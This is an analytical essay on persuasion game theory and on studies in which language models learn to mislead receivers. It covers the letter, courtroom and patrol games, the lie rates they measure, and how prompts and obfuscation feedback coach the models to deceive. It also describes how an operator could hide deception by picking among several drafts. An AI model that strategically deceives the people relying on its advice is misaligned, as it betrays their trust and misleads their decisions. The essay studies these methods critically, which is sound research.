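Without commitment, the letter game becomes cheap talk. The professor learns whether a student is strong and then writes whatever he likes, with no penalty or check. In equilibrium, each side does as well as it can given what the other does, and the employer uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs from the way the professor actually writes letters.

In every equilibrium the employer hires nobody. To see why, let $h(m)$ be the probability that he hires after reading letter $m$. The professor gets 1 from a hire whatever the student is like, so letter $m$ is worth $h(m)$ to him for strong and weak students alike. He therefore sends only letters for which $h$ takes its highest value, $h^*$. Suppose $h^*$ were greater than zero. The employer would then sometimes hire after every letter he receives, so after each of them he would have to think the student strong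 with probability at least 1/2. But his beliefs must average to the prior of 1/3, which would require

$$\frac13=\sum_m \Pr(m)\,\mu(\text{strong}\mid m)\ \ge\ \frac12 .$$

This is impossible, so $h^*$ is zero and both sides get 0.

The same proof works whenever the prior is below the threshold belief. In the courtroom example, the judge acquits everybody, as she would with no investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) starts from the premise that a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions and cannot commit has no credible way to inform a judge.

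If the professor is free to lie, neither honest letters nor optimal ones work. If the employer trusted every recommendation, the professor would recommend all 200 weak students as well. Both sides therefore lose the average of 1/3 per student that honest letters would have earned each of them.

The theory barely restricts what the professor writes in this game. No letter gets anybody hired, so he has no reason to prefer one letter to another. He may recommend every student, recommend none, or toss a coin for each, and any lie rate between zero and one occurs in some equilibrium. Equilibrium rules out only the patterns that would make some group of students worth hiring. For instance, a professor who recommends every strong student must also recommend at least half of the weak ones, since otherwise the employer would want to hire the recommended students.

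If the professor recommends exactly half of the weak students, he writes the same letters as under the optimal strategy with commitment, so an observer who saw only the letters could not tell which game he was playing. With commitment he earned 2/3 per student, but without it he earns nothing. The employer is indifferent in both cases, but without commitment he has to refuse, because if he hired on a recommendation, the professor would start to recommend everybody.

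A dislike of lying can partly replace commitment. Sobel notes that economists have studied senders who lose utility when they make false statements. Suppose a hire is worth 1 to the professor and each false recommendation lowers his utility by $c$. If $c$ is greater than 1, he never gains by lying, and the employer can trust his letters again. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, and the employer hires a recommended student with probability $c$. The professor's expected gain from recommending a weak student then equals the utility he loses by lying, so he is willing to do it half of the time. A recommended student is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the employer is willing to hire some of the time.

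In this equilibrium the lie rate is 1/2 whether $c$ is 0.1 or 0.9. A professor who cares more about honesty lies just as often, because the employer trusts him more, which makes each lie more tempting. If alignment training gives a language model something like an aversion to lying, we may not be able to infer the strength of that aversion from the model's lie rate against a strategic receiver.

### Can a language model commit?

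A study that compares a model's lie rate with the optimal one assumes that the model is playing the game with commitment. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that cheap talk is the right framework for AI advisers, because language models write after they have seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. They therefore tested models in a game where the two sides' interests partly coincide. The models revealed far more than cheap-talk theory predicts a sender can reveal in such a game.

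The timing alone does not rule out commitment, because the professor in the letter game also knows the student when he writes, and he can still be committed to his policy if something holds him to it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing holds a language model to its policy in a way that users can check.

This claim is partly wrong. Once a developer has trained a model and an operator (the company that offers it to users) has fixed its instructions, the model has a definite probability of giving each reply to each description of a student. These probabilities are a signalling scheme, and they are in place before any particular student comes along. A human professor may make an exception to his scheme for a student he likes, but if a model treats that student differently, the difference is already part of its scheme.

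The employer still does not know the scheme, and the operator can still change it by rewriting the instructions or replacing the model. The operator's commitment may therefore be the one that matters. Dughmi suggests that a sender could publish its code for receivers to audit. This would help with both problems, but less than it would for simpler software, because nobody can determine a language model's lie rate from its parameters. An auditor would have to test the model on many students whose quality is known and count how often it lies.

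### Learning the scheme from a record

In *Frequentist Persuasion*, a theoretical paper that does not deal with language models, Sood and Best (2025) study a receiver who learns from past cases. The sender commits to a scheme, but the receiver knows neither the scheme nor the prior and does not reason about the sender's motives. She sees a record of $K$ past cases, each with its message and its true state, and uses it to estimate how often each message has been true. Sood and Best prove that as the record grows, the sender's best scheme and payoff approach those of the standard theory, so a long record can replace the assumption that the receiver knows the scheme.

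Short records have different effects. Sood and Best study the courtroom game, in which a sender with lie rate $z$ and prior $\mu_0$ gets

$$V_K(z)=\bigl(\mu_0+z(1-\mu_0)\bigr)\,c_K(z).$$

The first factor is how often the sender makes the favourable claim. The second, $c_K(z)$, is the probability that the record makes the claim credible, which here means that at least half of the favourable claims in it were true. More lying raises the first factor and, when the record has three or more cases, lowers the second.

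At the textbook lie rate, exactly half of favourable claims are true in the long run, so in an actual record the share of true claims will be below half about as often as above it. A sender who used this rate would therefore persuade the receiver only about half of the time, even with a very long record. The sender does better to lie somewhat less, so that the share falls below half less often.

We can use the formula to calculate this margin in the letter game. Suppose the employer has a record of 100 past students. At the textbook lie rate of 1/2, the professor's recommendations are credible about 52 per cent of the time, and he earns about 0.35 per student instead of 2/3. His best lie rate is about 1/3, which makes his recommendations credible about 94 per cent of the time and earns him about 0.52 per student. The employer also gains an average of about 0.1 per student, compared with zero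 in the standard theory.

A very short record has the opposite effect. An employer who has seen one past case will hire on a recommendation only if the student in that case was recommended and turned out to be strong. The probability of this is 1/3 however often the professor recommends weak students, so the professor does best by recommending everybody. The employer then loses an average of 1/9 per student and would have done better to ignore the letters. As the record lengthens, the professor's best lie rate falls from 1 to well below 1/2, then eventually climbs back towards 1/2. Sood and Best prove that in the courtroom game the sender lies least at some finite record length. The receiver would prefer more data under any fixed scheme, but a longer record lets the sender aim closer to the threshold.

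The right benchmark for a language model therefore depends on how much experience the receiver has. In the letter game, a lie rate of 1/3 would be too cautious against an employer who knows the scheme, but about right against one who has seen 100 cases.

The model of Sood and Best still requires the sender to keep to one scheme, both while the record builds up and afterwards. Otherwise a professor could write honest letters until the employer trusted him, then recommend everyone. A language model that its operator never changes meets this requirement, but one updated every few months may not. Sood and Best mention an earlier paper, Best and Quigley (2024), that drops the requirement. Its senders cannot commit, its receivers do reason about the senders' incentives, and a coarse public record is enough to support the standard solution.

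Somebody must also find out the true states. An employer learns how the students he hired turned out, but may never learn about those he rejected. A person who asks a language model for advice a few times has a record so short that it could do more harm than good. A model's many users together have a long record, but only if somebody collects and checks their experiences.

A sender may also keep part of a commitment. In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender publicly commits to a first experiment and its outcome becomes known. The sender can then run more experiments in private and disclose only the results that help. The receiver does not know how many the sender is able to run. (If she did, the sender could run that number of uninformative experiments and disclose them all, which would prove that nothing was hidden.)

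Whether this freedom hurts the sender depends on whether the sender could gain from another experiment after the first. In the courtroom game, the prosecutor has no reason to look further after either result of the best investigation. Dai and colleagues show that the prosecutor can therefore still get the full commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the judge believes about the prosecutor's ability to run more tests. The letter game has the same structure.

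The result changes if the receiver has a middle option. Dai and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, which could stand for an employer rejecting a student, offering a junior post and offering a senior one. The employer offers the senior post if he thinks the probability that the student is strong is above 2/3, and the junior post if he thinks it is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the public test leaves him at even odds, the professor could privately run a second test that reveals the student's ability, and show the result only if it is good. Strong students would then get the senior post, and weak ones would still get the junior one. An employer who suspects this will treat the absence of a second result as bad news. If he is uncertain enough about how many tests the professor can run, no equilibrium gives the professor the full commitment payoff.

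An operator can generate several replies with a language model and pass on the one that suits it best. Suppose a model recommends every strong student and, in any single draft, recommends a weak student with probability 1/2. If the operator generates three drafts for each student and sends a recommendation whenever one appears, the lie rate rises to 7/8. A recommended student is then strong with probability 4/11, well below the threshold. These drafts add no evidence about the student, unlike the private experiments in Dai and colleagues' model, but in both cases the employer cannot see what the sender threw away. An employer who tested the model himself, one draft at a time, would measure a lie rate of 1/2 and keep hiring at a loss. A record of the letters that employers received would show the higher rate.

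## How are the three games put into words for a language model?

The textbook games consist of probabilities and payoffs. Because a language model reads and writes text, Li and colleagues replaced the state and the message with documents but kept the payoffs as numbers. The February 2025 version of their paper contains the main prompts for all three games. In the abstract of the version listed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they mention the letters, the patrols and the negotiation board game Diplomacy, but not the courtroom.

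In the 2025 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B filled almost every role. It wrote the student files, played both sender and receiver, scored the messages and proposed new strategies. Li and colleagues describe their models as aligned, but the name and link they give are for Meta's base model. Meta releases a separate version trained to follow instructions.

### From probabilities to documents

In the letter game, the state is a student file with a name, a grade average, and some projects, research and internships, and the message is a full letter. In the courtroom game, the state is a case file with the background, the defendant's guilt or innocence, one key piece of evidence that proves it, and two ambiguous pieces. The prosecutor's message is a written complaint to the judge. In the patrol game, the state is a deployment plan and the message is a public announcement.

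Li and colleagues print some of the resulting letters. Jane Smith, a weak student, has a grade average of 2.1 and has written a basic calculator in Python. In her letter, the professor admits that her record is poor and dwells on her resilience. For another weak student, the professor hides missed deadlines and makes the record look better than it is.

The payoffs are the same as in the textbook games and don't depend on how well a letter is written. Because the experimenters know the true state, they can calculate each side's payoff without asking a model to judge who did better.

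### What the sender and the receiver read

The professor's prompt begins with a description of the game copied from the paper, followed by a role, a writing style and the student file. In the repeated game, it also includes a record of earlier rounds. The role is "a self-interested rational player" who alone knows how good each student is. Li and colleagues then tell the professor that it may tell the truth or "conceal, confuse, or even provide some false information". The police may also falsely claim that a road will be patrolled. The prosecutor may omit evidence or interpret it misleadingly, but the prompt does not mention inventing any.

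The professor's role also includes two considerations that don't belong in a one-round game: the employer will discover a student's true quality after making an offer, and recommending everybody may not serve the professor's "long-term benefit". The textbook professor avoids recommending everybody only because the employer knows the signalling scheme. A model that recommends few weak students in the one-round game may therefore be responding to these remarks about the future rather than to the employer's threshold belief.

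The employer's prompt contains the matching warning that professors may hide, confuse or falsify. Li and colleagues tell the employer to guess the student's quality by Bayes' rule and then choose the best response to that guess. This works in the letter game only because the threshold for hiring is one half, so the best response to the more likely quality is always the right decision. An employer who needed to be 90 per cent sure would, by following these instructions, wrongly hire a student who was only 60 per cent likely to be strong. The judge's and driver's prompts avoid this problem because they base the decision on the likelihood of guilt or of a patrol.

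### Three versions of each game

Li and colleagues built each game in three versions. The simplest uses the textbook's two messages. A model scores how strongly a letter supports the student, from 0 to 1, and rounding the score to 0 or 1 makes the letter either a refusal or a recommendation. The patrol announcements need no scoring, because they already state for each road whether an officer will be there.

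Because of this rounding, a letter can count as a lie even if every sentence in it is true. Jane Smith's letter is frank about her grades and warm about her prospects. If it scored 0.6, it would count as a recommendation for a weak student and raise the lie rate.

In the second version, the receiver reads the whole text unaltered. This makes the professor's task harder than in the textbook game, because the optimal strategy requires that the employer cannot tell a recommended weak student from a strong one. A letter that discloses a grade average of 2.1 reveals a weak student however warmly it ends, so the professor would have to hide or invent details as well as give a false recommendation. Two professors with the same lie rate could therefore leave the employer with quite different beliefs.

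In the third version, the same two players play five rounds. The receiver remembers earlier messages and the rewards that followed, and can punish a sender who has misled it. Li and colleagues could not compute an exact solution for this version, so it has no benchmark like the 1/2 in the letter game.

### How the solver searches for a strategy

Li and colleagues did not retrain the model. They changed only a short line in each prompt, made up of a category and a word, such as "Tone: positive" for the professor. Their method for choosing these lines comes from Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, who used it for negotiations over meetings and fruit and for debates. It treats each line as a move in an ordinary game:

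1. Each side starts with a pool containing one style.
2. The models play sample games with every pair of styles, and the average payoffs fill a table.
3. A standard game solver finds a mixed strategy for each side, which is a probability for each style in the pool.
4. A language model looks for a style that does better against the other side's current mixture.
5. If either side has found a new style, it goes into the pool and the procedure returns to step 2. If neither has, the search ends.

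The search can end because no better style exists or because the model failed to suggest one. Li and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium, but the proof relies on a method that finds a nearly best response at each step. A language model that suggests phrases is not guaranteed to find one.

Telling a debater which style to use also controls the text only loosely. Gemp and colleagues asked a separate model to identify which of three styles of argument a debater had been told to use, and it was right in 75 of 100 cases.

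For the one-round games, the new styles come from OPRO, a method that uses a language model as an optimiser. The researchers give the model the ten best categories found so far, with their rewards, and ask it eight times for another. The model first chooses a category, such as tone, and then a word to go with it. To save computation, Li and colleagues keep only the ten styles that the mixed strategy uses most.

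The five-round games need styles that can change between rounds, so Li and colleagues use FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs and improves them. Each program takes the record of earlier rounds and returns a style for the next. One program printed in the paper makes the professor's praise more intense after at least two successes in a row, if the average reward is above one half. The corresponding program for the employer sets a strict threshold after repeated losses.

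None of the printed sender programs uses the current student, defendant or patrol plan. Each program chooses a style for the round, and the model must then decide how to apply it to the current case. The programs for the patrol game also contain what looks like leftover test code, which adds random patrols, driving and rewards to the record after each choice of style. If Li and colleagues ran these programs as printed, the programs chose later styles partly in response to invented events.

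### Why the solver needs commitment

A small example shows why the solver cannot simply look for an equilibrium between writers and readers. Suppose the professor has two styles. "Candid" recommends every strong student and no weak one, while "positive" recommends every strong student and 80 per cent of the weak. A trusting employer hires on every recommendation, and a sceptical one never hires. The letter game then gives these average payoffs:

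| | Trusting employer | Sceptical employer |
|---|---|---|
| Candid professor | 0.33 for the professor, 0.33 for the employer | 0 for both |
| Positive professor | 0.87 for the professor, −0.20 for the employer | 0 for both |

The professor does better with "positive" if there is any chance that the employer trusts him, but when he chooses "positive", the employer does better as a sceptic. In every equilibrium of this table, the employer never hires and both sides get nothing, as in cheap talk.

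If the professor commits to using "candid" three times in eight and "positive" five times in eight, the lie rate is $\tfrac58\times0.8=\tfrac12$, the textbook optimum. The two styles are the same as before, but an employer who knows the mixture can respond to it, and the professor earns 2/3.

Li and colleagues add commitment to the verbalised game by describing the sender's style in the receiver's prompt. They also add a penalty to the sender's reward for messages that the receiver has no reason to obey.

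### The obedience penalty and the push towards obfuscation

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) found the standard obedience constraint too rigid for programs that learn by trial and error. When there are only as many messages as actions, the receiver tends either to follow the sender completely or to ignore it, and early mistakes can permanently destroy trust. The paper therefore allows more messages than actions. Li and colleagues adopt this extended obedience constraint because a letter can support a student to many degrees.

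They turn the constraint into a penalty on the sender's reward. Take the letter game with truth rate $x$, lie rate $y$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$. If the employer follows the recommendations, the professor's adjusted payoff is

$$\frac{x+2y}{3}+\lambda\,\frac{x-2y}{3}=\frac{(1+\lambda)x+2(1-\lambda)y}{3}.$$

The first fraction is the chance of a hire, and the second is the employer's gain from obeying. The professor does best to recommend every weak student if $\lambda$ is below 1 and none of them if it is above 1. At 1, every lie rate gives him the same payoff, so no fixed weight can lead him to a lie rate of 1/2. The weight has to rise when the employer loses by obeying and fall when the employer gains. Li and colleagues let it adjust this way in their proof, but they list no weights for the experiments.

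A penalty that applied only when the employer lost on average would also work, provided the average covered many students, because any weight above 1 would then stop the professor at a lie rate of 1/2. Li and colleagues estimate the constraint from the current state and one alternative action, which they pick using a model's prediction of the receiver's behaviour. A recommendation for a single weak student always looks like a violation, so penalising each such case separately would push the professor towards a lie rate of zero. They do not make clear how they combined the estimates.

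Another component instead encourages the sender to mislead. Li and colleagues found that the sender struggled to hide or blur the truth, which slowed the search, and they attributed this to alignment. They had a model rate how far each message concealed or obscured the true state, and the sender used this feedback to revise its text in three rounds of self-criticism at each step of the search. Adding the rating to the reward had worked less well. When this system produces a misleading letter, the sender has therefore been coached repeatedly as well as given explicit permission to mislead.

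### Does a writing style amount to commitment?

The receiver's prompt gives the sender's writing styles and the probability of each. For the professor in the example it might read "candid, 0.375; positive, 0.625". The employer needs to know how often this professor recommends weak students. If style $k$ has probability $q_k$ and lie rate $y_k$, the professor's overall lie rate is

$$y=\sum_k q_k\,y_k .$$

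The prompt supplies each $q_k$ but none of the $y_k$, so the employer reads the same description whether "positive" means praising 40, 80 or 100 per cent of weak students. At 40 per cent, a recommended student is strong with probability 2/3, and the employer should clearly hire. At 80 per cent, that probability is 1/2, and the overall lie rate is also 1/2. At 100 per cent, the probability is 4/9, and the employer should refuse.

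Two features of the design may partly make up for the missing information. The same model plays both parts, so the employer may have a rough idea of how far to trust a "positive" letter from such a writer. The solver also adjusts the employer's style to the payoffs, so if trust leads to losses, it will switch to a stricter style. But this adjustment is closer to learning from a record of past cases than to knowing a scheme in advance.

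*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises Li and colleagues for fixing the scheme in the receiver's prompt instead of having the sender communicate it. In the 2025 paper's design, the sender describes its own habits as part of the message. For example, a car seller asks the buyer to assume that the seller lies 80 per cent of the time when the car is bad.

This supplies the number that a writing style leaves out. The buyer from the used-car example, with a prior of 0.4, could work out that a car praised by this seller is sound with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.8\times0.6)$, or about 0.45. This is well below the threshold of 2/3, so the buyer should not buy. However, nothing forces the seller to state the true figure. A seller who lies every time can also claim to lie only 20 per cent of the time, which would raise the buyer's belief to about 0.77 and produce a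 sale. He and colleagues describe their method as a rhetorical tactic for a single conversation, with no later check on what the sender claimed.

An experimenter could combine the strengths of both designs by running each style on a few hundred student files, counting the recommendations, and putting the measured truth rate and lie rate in the employer's prompt. The receiver would then know the sender's scheme in numbers, and the sender could not misstate it. In the version with free-text letters, these rates would not fully describe the scheme, because the details of a letter can also reveal the student's quality.

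### The investigation becomes a choice of evidence

Li and colleagues judged that a real investigation would be too hard for language models to simulate, so they based the courtroom on the letter game instead. The prosecutor already has the evidence and decides how to present it. The textbook prosecutor had to report whatever his test found, but in the verbalised version he knows from the file whether the defendant is guilty and doesn't have to report anything.

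A prosecutor who can withhold evidence but not fake it, and who has made no commitment, shows proof of guilt whenever the file contains it. If the judge sees no proof, her belief in guilt falls below its starting value of 0.3, because a guilty defendant's file would probably have contained some. Ambiguous evidence cannot raise that belief to one half, provided it turns up equally often against guilty and innocent people. She therefore convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and nobody else. The prosecutor gets 0.3, the same as from a perfect investigation.

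With commitment, he can still reach the textbook payoff of 0.6, but only if he withholds the proof of guilt in all 30 guilty cases. He also withholds the proof of innocence in 30 of the 70 innocent cases and discloses it in the other 40. The judge then sees 60 cases with only ambiguous evidence. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. Each time the prosecutor shows proof of guilt, he removes a guilty defendant from this group, so the judge will convict one fewer innocent defendant from it. If he shows the proof in a fraction $z$ of guilty cases, his best conviction rate is $0.6-0.3z$.

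A prosecutor who presents his strongest evidence against every guilty defendant therefore loses the whole benefit of persuasion if the judge reasons well. When a model reduces each complaint to "guilty" or "not guilty", the evidence disappears and the textbook lie rate of 3/7 becomes the right comparison again. With free-text complaints, that rate is the right comparison only if complaints against guilty and innocent defendants look alike.

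The prosecutor in the verbalised game can also mislead, whereas the textbook prosecutor only reports a true result from a poor test. This places the verbalised game somewhere between a game of withheld evidence and cheap talk. In one printed case, the file records that the defendant, Emily Carter, is innocent, and location data place her far from the scene of the crime. The prosecutor argues that she is guilty, playing down the location data, stressing partial fingerprints and a distant eyewitness, and suggesting that she could have left a party for long enough to commit the crime.

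Other researchers have made a similar substitution. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the prosecutor is told to "strategically reveal the evidence" and to choose how to frame it in each round. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the sender is first told to "design an information structure", the textbook task. But over the three rounds that follow, the sender can present only evidence it has seen, so it selects from existing facts instead of designing a test.

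### Three miles and two officers

For the patrol game, Li and colleagues use a three-mile road with two officers, so the prior for each mile is 2/3. The threshold belief is again $V/K$, the gain from speeding divided by the fine. They give no values for $V$ and $K$, so the game could fall into either of two cases.

If $V/K$ is 2/3 or less, the police need not say anything, because drivers already think an officer is likely enough on every mile that they obey the limit on all three. This is true in the 100-mile example, where the fine is twice the gain from speeding. Persuasion helps only when the fine is more than $V$ but less than $1.5V$.

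Take $K=1.25V$, which makes the threshold 0.8. The general formula gives a lie rate of 1/2: the police always announce the two miles that have officers, and half of the time they add the third. A driver who judges each mile separately thinks that an announced mile has an officer with probability

$$\frac{2/3}{2/3+\tfrac12\times\tfrac13}=0.8,$$

and slows down there. On average drivers obey on 2.5 miles, compared with two if the police are honest and none if they are silent.

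This calculation breaks down if drivers know that there are exactly two officers and read the whole announcement. Li and colleagues do not discuss the problem, but it follows from simple counting. Write $\mu_i$ for the posterior that mile $i$ has an officer. Since exactly two miles have one, every announcement must leave

$$\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3=2 .$$

If drivers obeyed on all three miles, each posterior would be at least $V/K$, so the three would sum to at least $3V/K$. When $V/K$ is above 2/3, that sum would exceed 2, which is impossible. Drivers therefore obey on at most two miles whatever the police announce, and an honest announcement already gets drivers to obey on two.

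The textbook lie rate now hurts the police. When they claim that all three miles have officers, drivers know that one claim is false but not which. The drivers' posterior probability of an officer on each mile goes back to 2/3, below the threshold of 0.8, and they speed everywhere. This happens half of the time, so drivers obey the limit on an average of one mile, instead of the two they would have if the police were honest.

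Some lying remains harmless. The police could always announce two miles but, with probability $e$, name one of the two wrong pairs at random. An announced mile would then have an officer with probability $1-e/2$, so at a threshold of 0.8, drivers would keep obeying on both announced miles as long as $e$ was no more than 0.4. The lie rate is also $e$, because the police announce the mile without an officer exactly when they name a wrong pair. Any lie rate from zero to 0.4 can therefore be optimal, and a model that lies in 30 per cent of cases may do just as well as an honest one.

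This effect is so large because the road is short. With $G$ officers and a threshold of $t$, no announcement can make drivers obey on more than $G/t$ miles, and the number of miles must be whole. On a 100-mile road with a threshold of 0.8, ten officers could slow traffic on 12 miles, so rounding down loses only half a mile from the limit of 12.5. On the three-mile road, rounding down lowers the limit from 2.5 miles to 2, which leaves the police nothing to gain over honesty.

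The correct benchmark therefore depends on what the drivers know. The role in their prompt gives only the probability that each road is patrolled, 2/3. Only the police are told directly that two officers cover three miles. However, Li and colleagues also include their general description of the game in the prompts, which says that each of $G$ officers patrols one mile out of $Z$. A driver who has to decide about three roads and reads that the probability is $G/Z=2/3$ can work out that there are two officers. Whether the model playing the police has any reason to lie depends on whether a small language model playing the driver makes this inference, which has to be tested.

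The printed examples do not always follow the two-officer rule either. In an honest announcement for a town called Springfield, two named roads have officers and a third, River Road, has none. In the deceptive one, the police falsely claim that Cedar Lane has a patrol and admit that Parkway Drive and Maple Street have none. If those are all the roads in the plan, there are no officers at all, and a driver who knew the rule would see that the announcement was false because it leaves at most one road with a patrol instead of two.

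## How often did the models lie in the three games?

In all three games, the models sometimes claimed the state was favourable when it was not. In the one-round versions, they also claimed it was favourable essentially every time it was. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had found the textbook solutions. They report the lie rates only in charts. The only numerical results in the text are a truth rate of 1 and a score of about 0.1 for the players' distance from equilibrium. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what raises or lowers the lie rate than of any exact rate.

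All of these results come from the February 2025 version. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Li and colleagues again claim to reproduce the theoretical results, but they give no rates. They mention new experiments with Diplomacy but not the courtroom game, so it is safest to credit the courtroom results to the 2025 version only.

### The lie rates and their benchmarks

The two-message version allows the most direct comparison with theory. Li and colleagues ran each game with 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run) and averaged the results. They compared the models with the exact solution and with the learning algorithm of Lin and colleagues, in which the professor sends a 0 or 1 instead of a letter.

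In the letter game, the exact lie rate is 1/2. Lin and colleagues had already found that whether learning algorithms reach this rate depends on the training method, even when the payoffs are the same. With the obedience constraint, the professor's algorithm reached the outcome best for the professor. Without it, training ended in the outcome worst for both sides, where the letters get nobody hired. With DIAL, which was designed for teammates and also trains the sender on the receiver's learning signal, the professor's algorithm became honest.

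Even with the constraint, the lie rate depends on the experimenter's settings. Lin and colleagues could require that the employer gain at least a margin $\varepsilon$ from obeying, and found that a larger margin made the professor more honest. With a lie rate of $y$, the employer gains $(1-2y)/3$ per student, so a margin of $\varepsilon$ limits the lie rate to $(1-3\varepsilon)/2$. A margin of 0.1 would lower the limit from 0.5 to 0.35. Li and colleagues took two settings for their baseline from the earlier paper's sensitivity analysis, so the baseline's target lie rate may not be exactly 1/2, and a model that matches the baseline has not necessarily matched the optimum.

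The best lie rate in the courtroom game is exactly 3/7, or about 0.43. This is so close to 1/2 that a model with a fixed habit of lying about half of the time would seem to solve both games. An experimenter would need roughly 760 unfavourable cases from each game to tell the two rates apart at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power. Changing the prior would be more informative. If only one defendant in ten were guilty, the best lie rate would be 1/9, and a prosecutor who still lied half of the time would persuade nobody.

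The patrol results are the hardest to interpret because Li and colleagues do not give the fine for speeding, $K$, or the driver's gain from it, $V$. With two officers on three miles, the textbook formula gives a lie rate of $2(K/V-1)$, which is close to zero when the fine barely exceeds the gain and reaches 1 when the fine is one and a half times the gain. The same measured lie rate could therefore be much too high or much too low, depending on the two values. The formula also no longer applies if the drivers work out that there are only two officers.

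The average lie rate over 20 runs can also match the optimal strategy when no individual run does. Suppose the professor is completely honest in ten runs and recommends everybody in the other ten. The average lie rate is then 1/2, as in the textbook. But an employer who knows which strategy the professor is using hires nobody in the second ten runs, so the professor earns an average of only 1/6 per student instead of 2/3. The average would therefore show that the models found the optimal strategy only if the individual runs were also close to it.

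The lie rate also depends on the model that decides whether a letter counts as a recommendation. If that model recognised every real recommendation but mistook one refusal in five for a recommendation, a fully honest professor would appear to have a truth rate of 1 and a lie rate of 0.2. Li and colleagues checked the sorting by having GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, label the professor's and prosecutor's messages. They then plotted the sender model's internal representations of these messages as points. The two groups were easier to tell apart after the sorting step, but the plot does not give the rate of false recommendations needed to correct the lie rate.

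### What an exploitability of 0.1 means

*Exploitability* measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best responses. Li and colleagues report that it fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations of the search in the two-message version, which they take as a sign that the players had come close to equilibrium.

The usual measure of closeness to equilibrium, based on what one player could gain by switching while the other stays put, would be misleading in a persuasion game because it would rate useless letters as a perfect equilibrium and the optimal ones as a poor one. At the textbook optimum, the professor earns 2/3 per student. If the employer kept hiring every recommended student, the professor could recommend everybody and earn 1, a gain of 1/3. If the employer ignored all letters, neither side could gain by switching alone.

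A suitable measure has to include commitment or a substitute for it. Li and colleagues' algorithm includes in the payoffs a penalty for messages the receiver has no reason to obey. A large enough penalty removes the professor's gain from recommending everybody, but it also means that the 0.1 is probably not measured in ordinary payoffs.

Even if it is measured in ordinary payoffs, an exploitability of 0.1 is consistent with any lie rate between 0.35 and 0.65. At a lie rate of 0.35, a professor with an obedient employer earns about 0.57, which is 0.1 below the maximum. At 0.65, the employer loses 0.1 per student by obeying and would gain that much by refusing. The true gain from switching could also be larger than 0.1 if the measure covers only the styles that a language model suggested.

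### Full letters instead of two messages

When the receiver read the whole text, the models did slightly worse than in the two-message version. It is surprising that the loss was so small, because a full letter can include details, such as poor grades, that reveal a weak student. Either the professor hid these details well, or the model that played the employer made little use of them.

Li and colleagues kept at most ten writing styles in their main experiments. When they varied this limit, keeping very few styles made performance much worse, but the limit had a negligible effect once it reached about 10 to 15. The main experiments were therefore at the low end of that range.

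The printed messages come from these one-round games with full text. In the honest letter for Jane Smith, a weak student, the professor explains that she struggled to manage her time alongside a part-time job and presents her as someone who learns from her mistakes. In the fabricated letter, he hides another student's missed deadlines. Li and colleagues argue that the honest letter builds the professor's credibility over time and the fabricated one puts it at risk. But in a one-round game, the professor writes no later letters for his credibility to affect. The employer can trust his recommendations only if he refuses to recommend enough of the weak students, and two sample letters cannot show how often he refuses.

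A similar pair of complaints comes from the courtroom. John Smith is innocent, and surveillance footage shows him near his home at the time of the crime. The prosecutor presents this footage openly, along with cash found in Smith's home and an uncertain eyewitness. Emily Carter is also innocent, but the prosecutor plays down the location data that clear her. Li and colleagues suggest that this mixture of honesty and manipulation leads the judge to trust every complaint.

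This follows only if the prosecutor accuses at most 3/7 of innocent defendants and the judge cannot tell those complaints from the ones against guilty defendants. Emily Carter's complaint does not meet the second condition. A judge who knew that each case file contains one conclusive piece of evidence would acquit her as soon as the prosecutor mentioned the location data, however much he played it down.

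Li and colleagues make a clearer mistake in explaining the patrol game. They argue that drivers do best to believe every announcement because the fine is larger than the gain from speeding. But if the fine is 1.25 times the gain, for example, a driver who thinks an officer is present with probability 0.7 should still speed, because the threshold belief is 0.8.

### Five rounds with the same receiver

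In the five-round version, the sender's lie rate ended at what Li and colleagues call a relatively low level, and overall performance was noticeably worse than in the one-round version. They describe a kind of bargaining in which the sender starts out mostly honest, finds that deception benefits it, and settles on less deception after the receiver retaliates against too much of it.

These swings occurred across iterations of the strategy search, so they do not show that a professor changed his behaviour between the first letter and the fifth. Li and colleagues point out that a sender could be honest in the early rounds to build trust and then exploit it. An average over five rounds can hide this pattern, since a professor who never lied in the first four rounds but recommended every weak student in the last would have a lie rate of only 0.2.

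Theory also doesn't predict that five rounds will make an uncommitted sender honest. In the last round, the professor has no later rounds to consider, so the game is cheap talk and the employer hires nobody. Both sides know this in the fourth round, so honesty then cannot benefit the professor later, and the employer again hires nobody. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so persuasion fails from the start if both sides know that there are five rounds.

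The models likely behaved differently for two reasons. First, a model playing the employer may react to past losses without reasoning backwards from the last round. Second, the search chooses a program for all five rounds before play begins. If the employer's strategy adapts to that program, the program works as a partial commitment, even though the professor could gain by departing from it in the last round.

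Li and colleagues also write that honest behaviour increased compared with the one-round version. They may mean the lower lie rate, or the rise in the truth rate during the search. They cannot mean the final truth rate if it was already 1 in the one-round version.

### Why a truth rate of 1 is weak evidence of honesty

The professor and the employer both want strong students to be hired, so even a professor who cared nothing about honesty would recommend every strong student. This is why the textbook solution has a truth rate of 1. Li and colleagues speculate that the models' truth rate reached this optimum because alignment makes it easier for a model to settle on honest strategies, such as describing a strong student truthfully, but the professor's incentives could also explain it.

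The table compares several ways of writing letters. In each case, the employer hires every recommended student, and the payoffs are averages per student.

| Professor's policy | Truth rate | Lie rate | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends only strong students | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Recommends all strong students and half of the weak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
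| Recommends everybody | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
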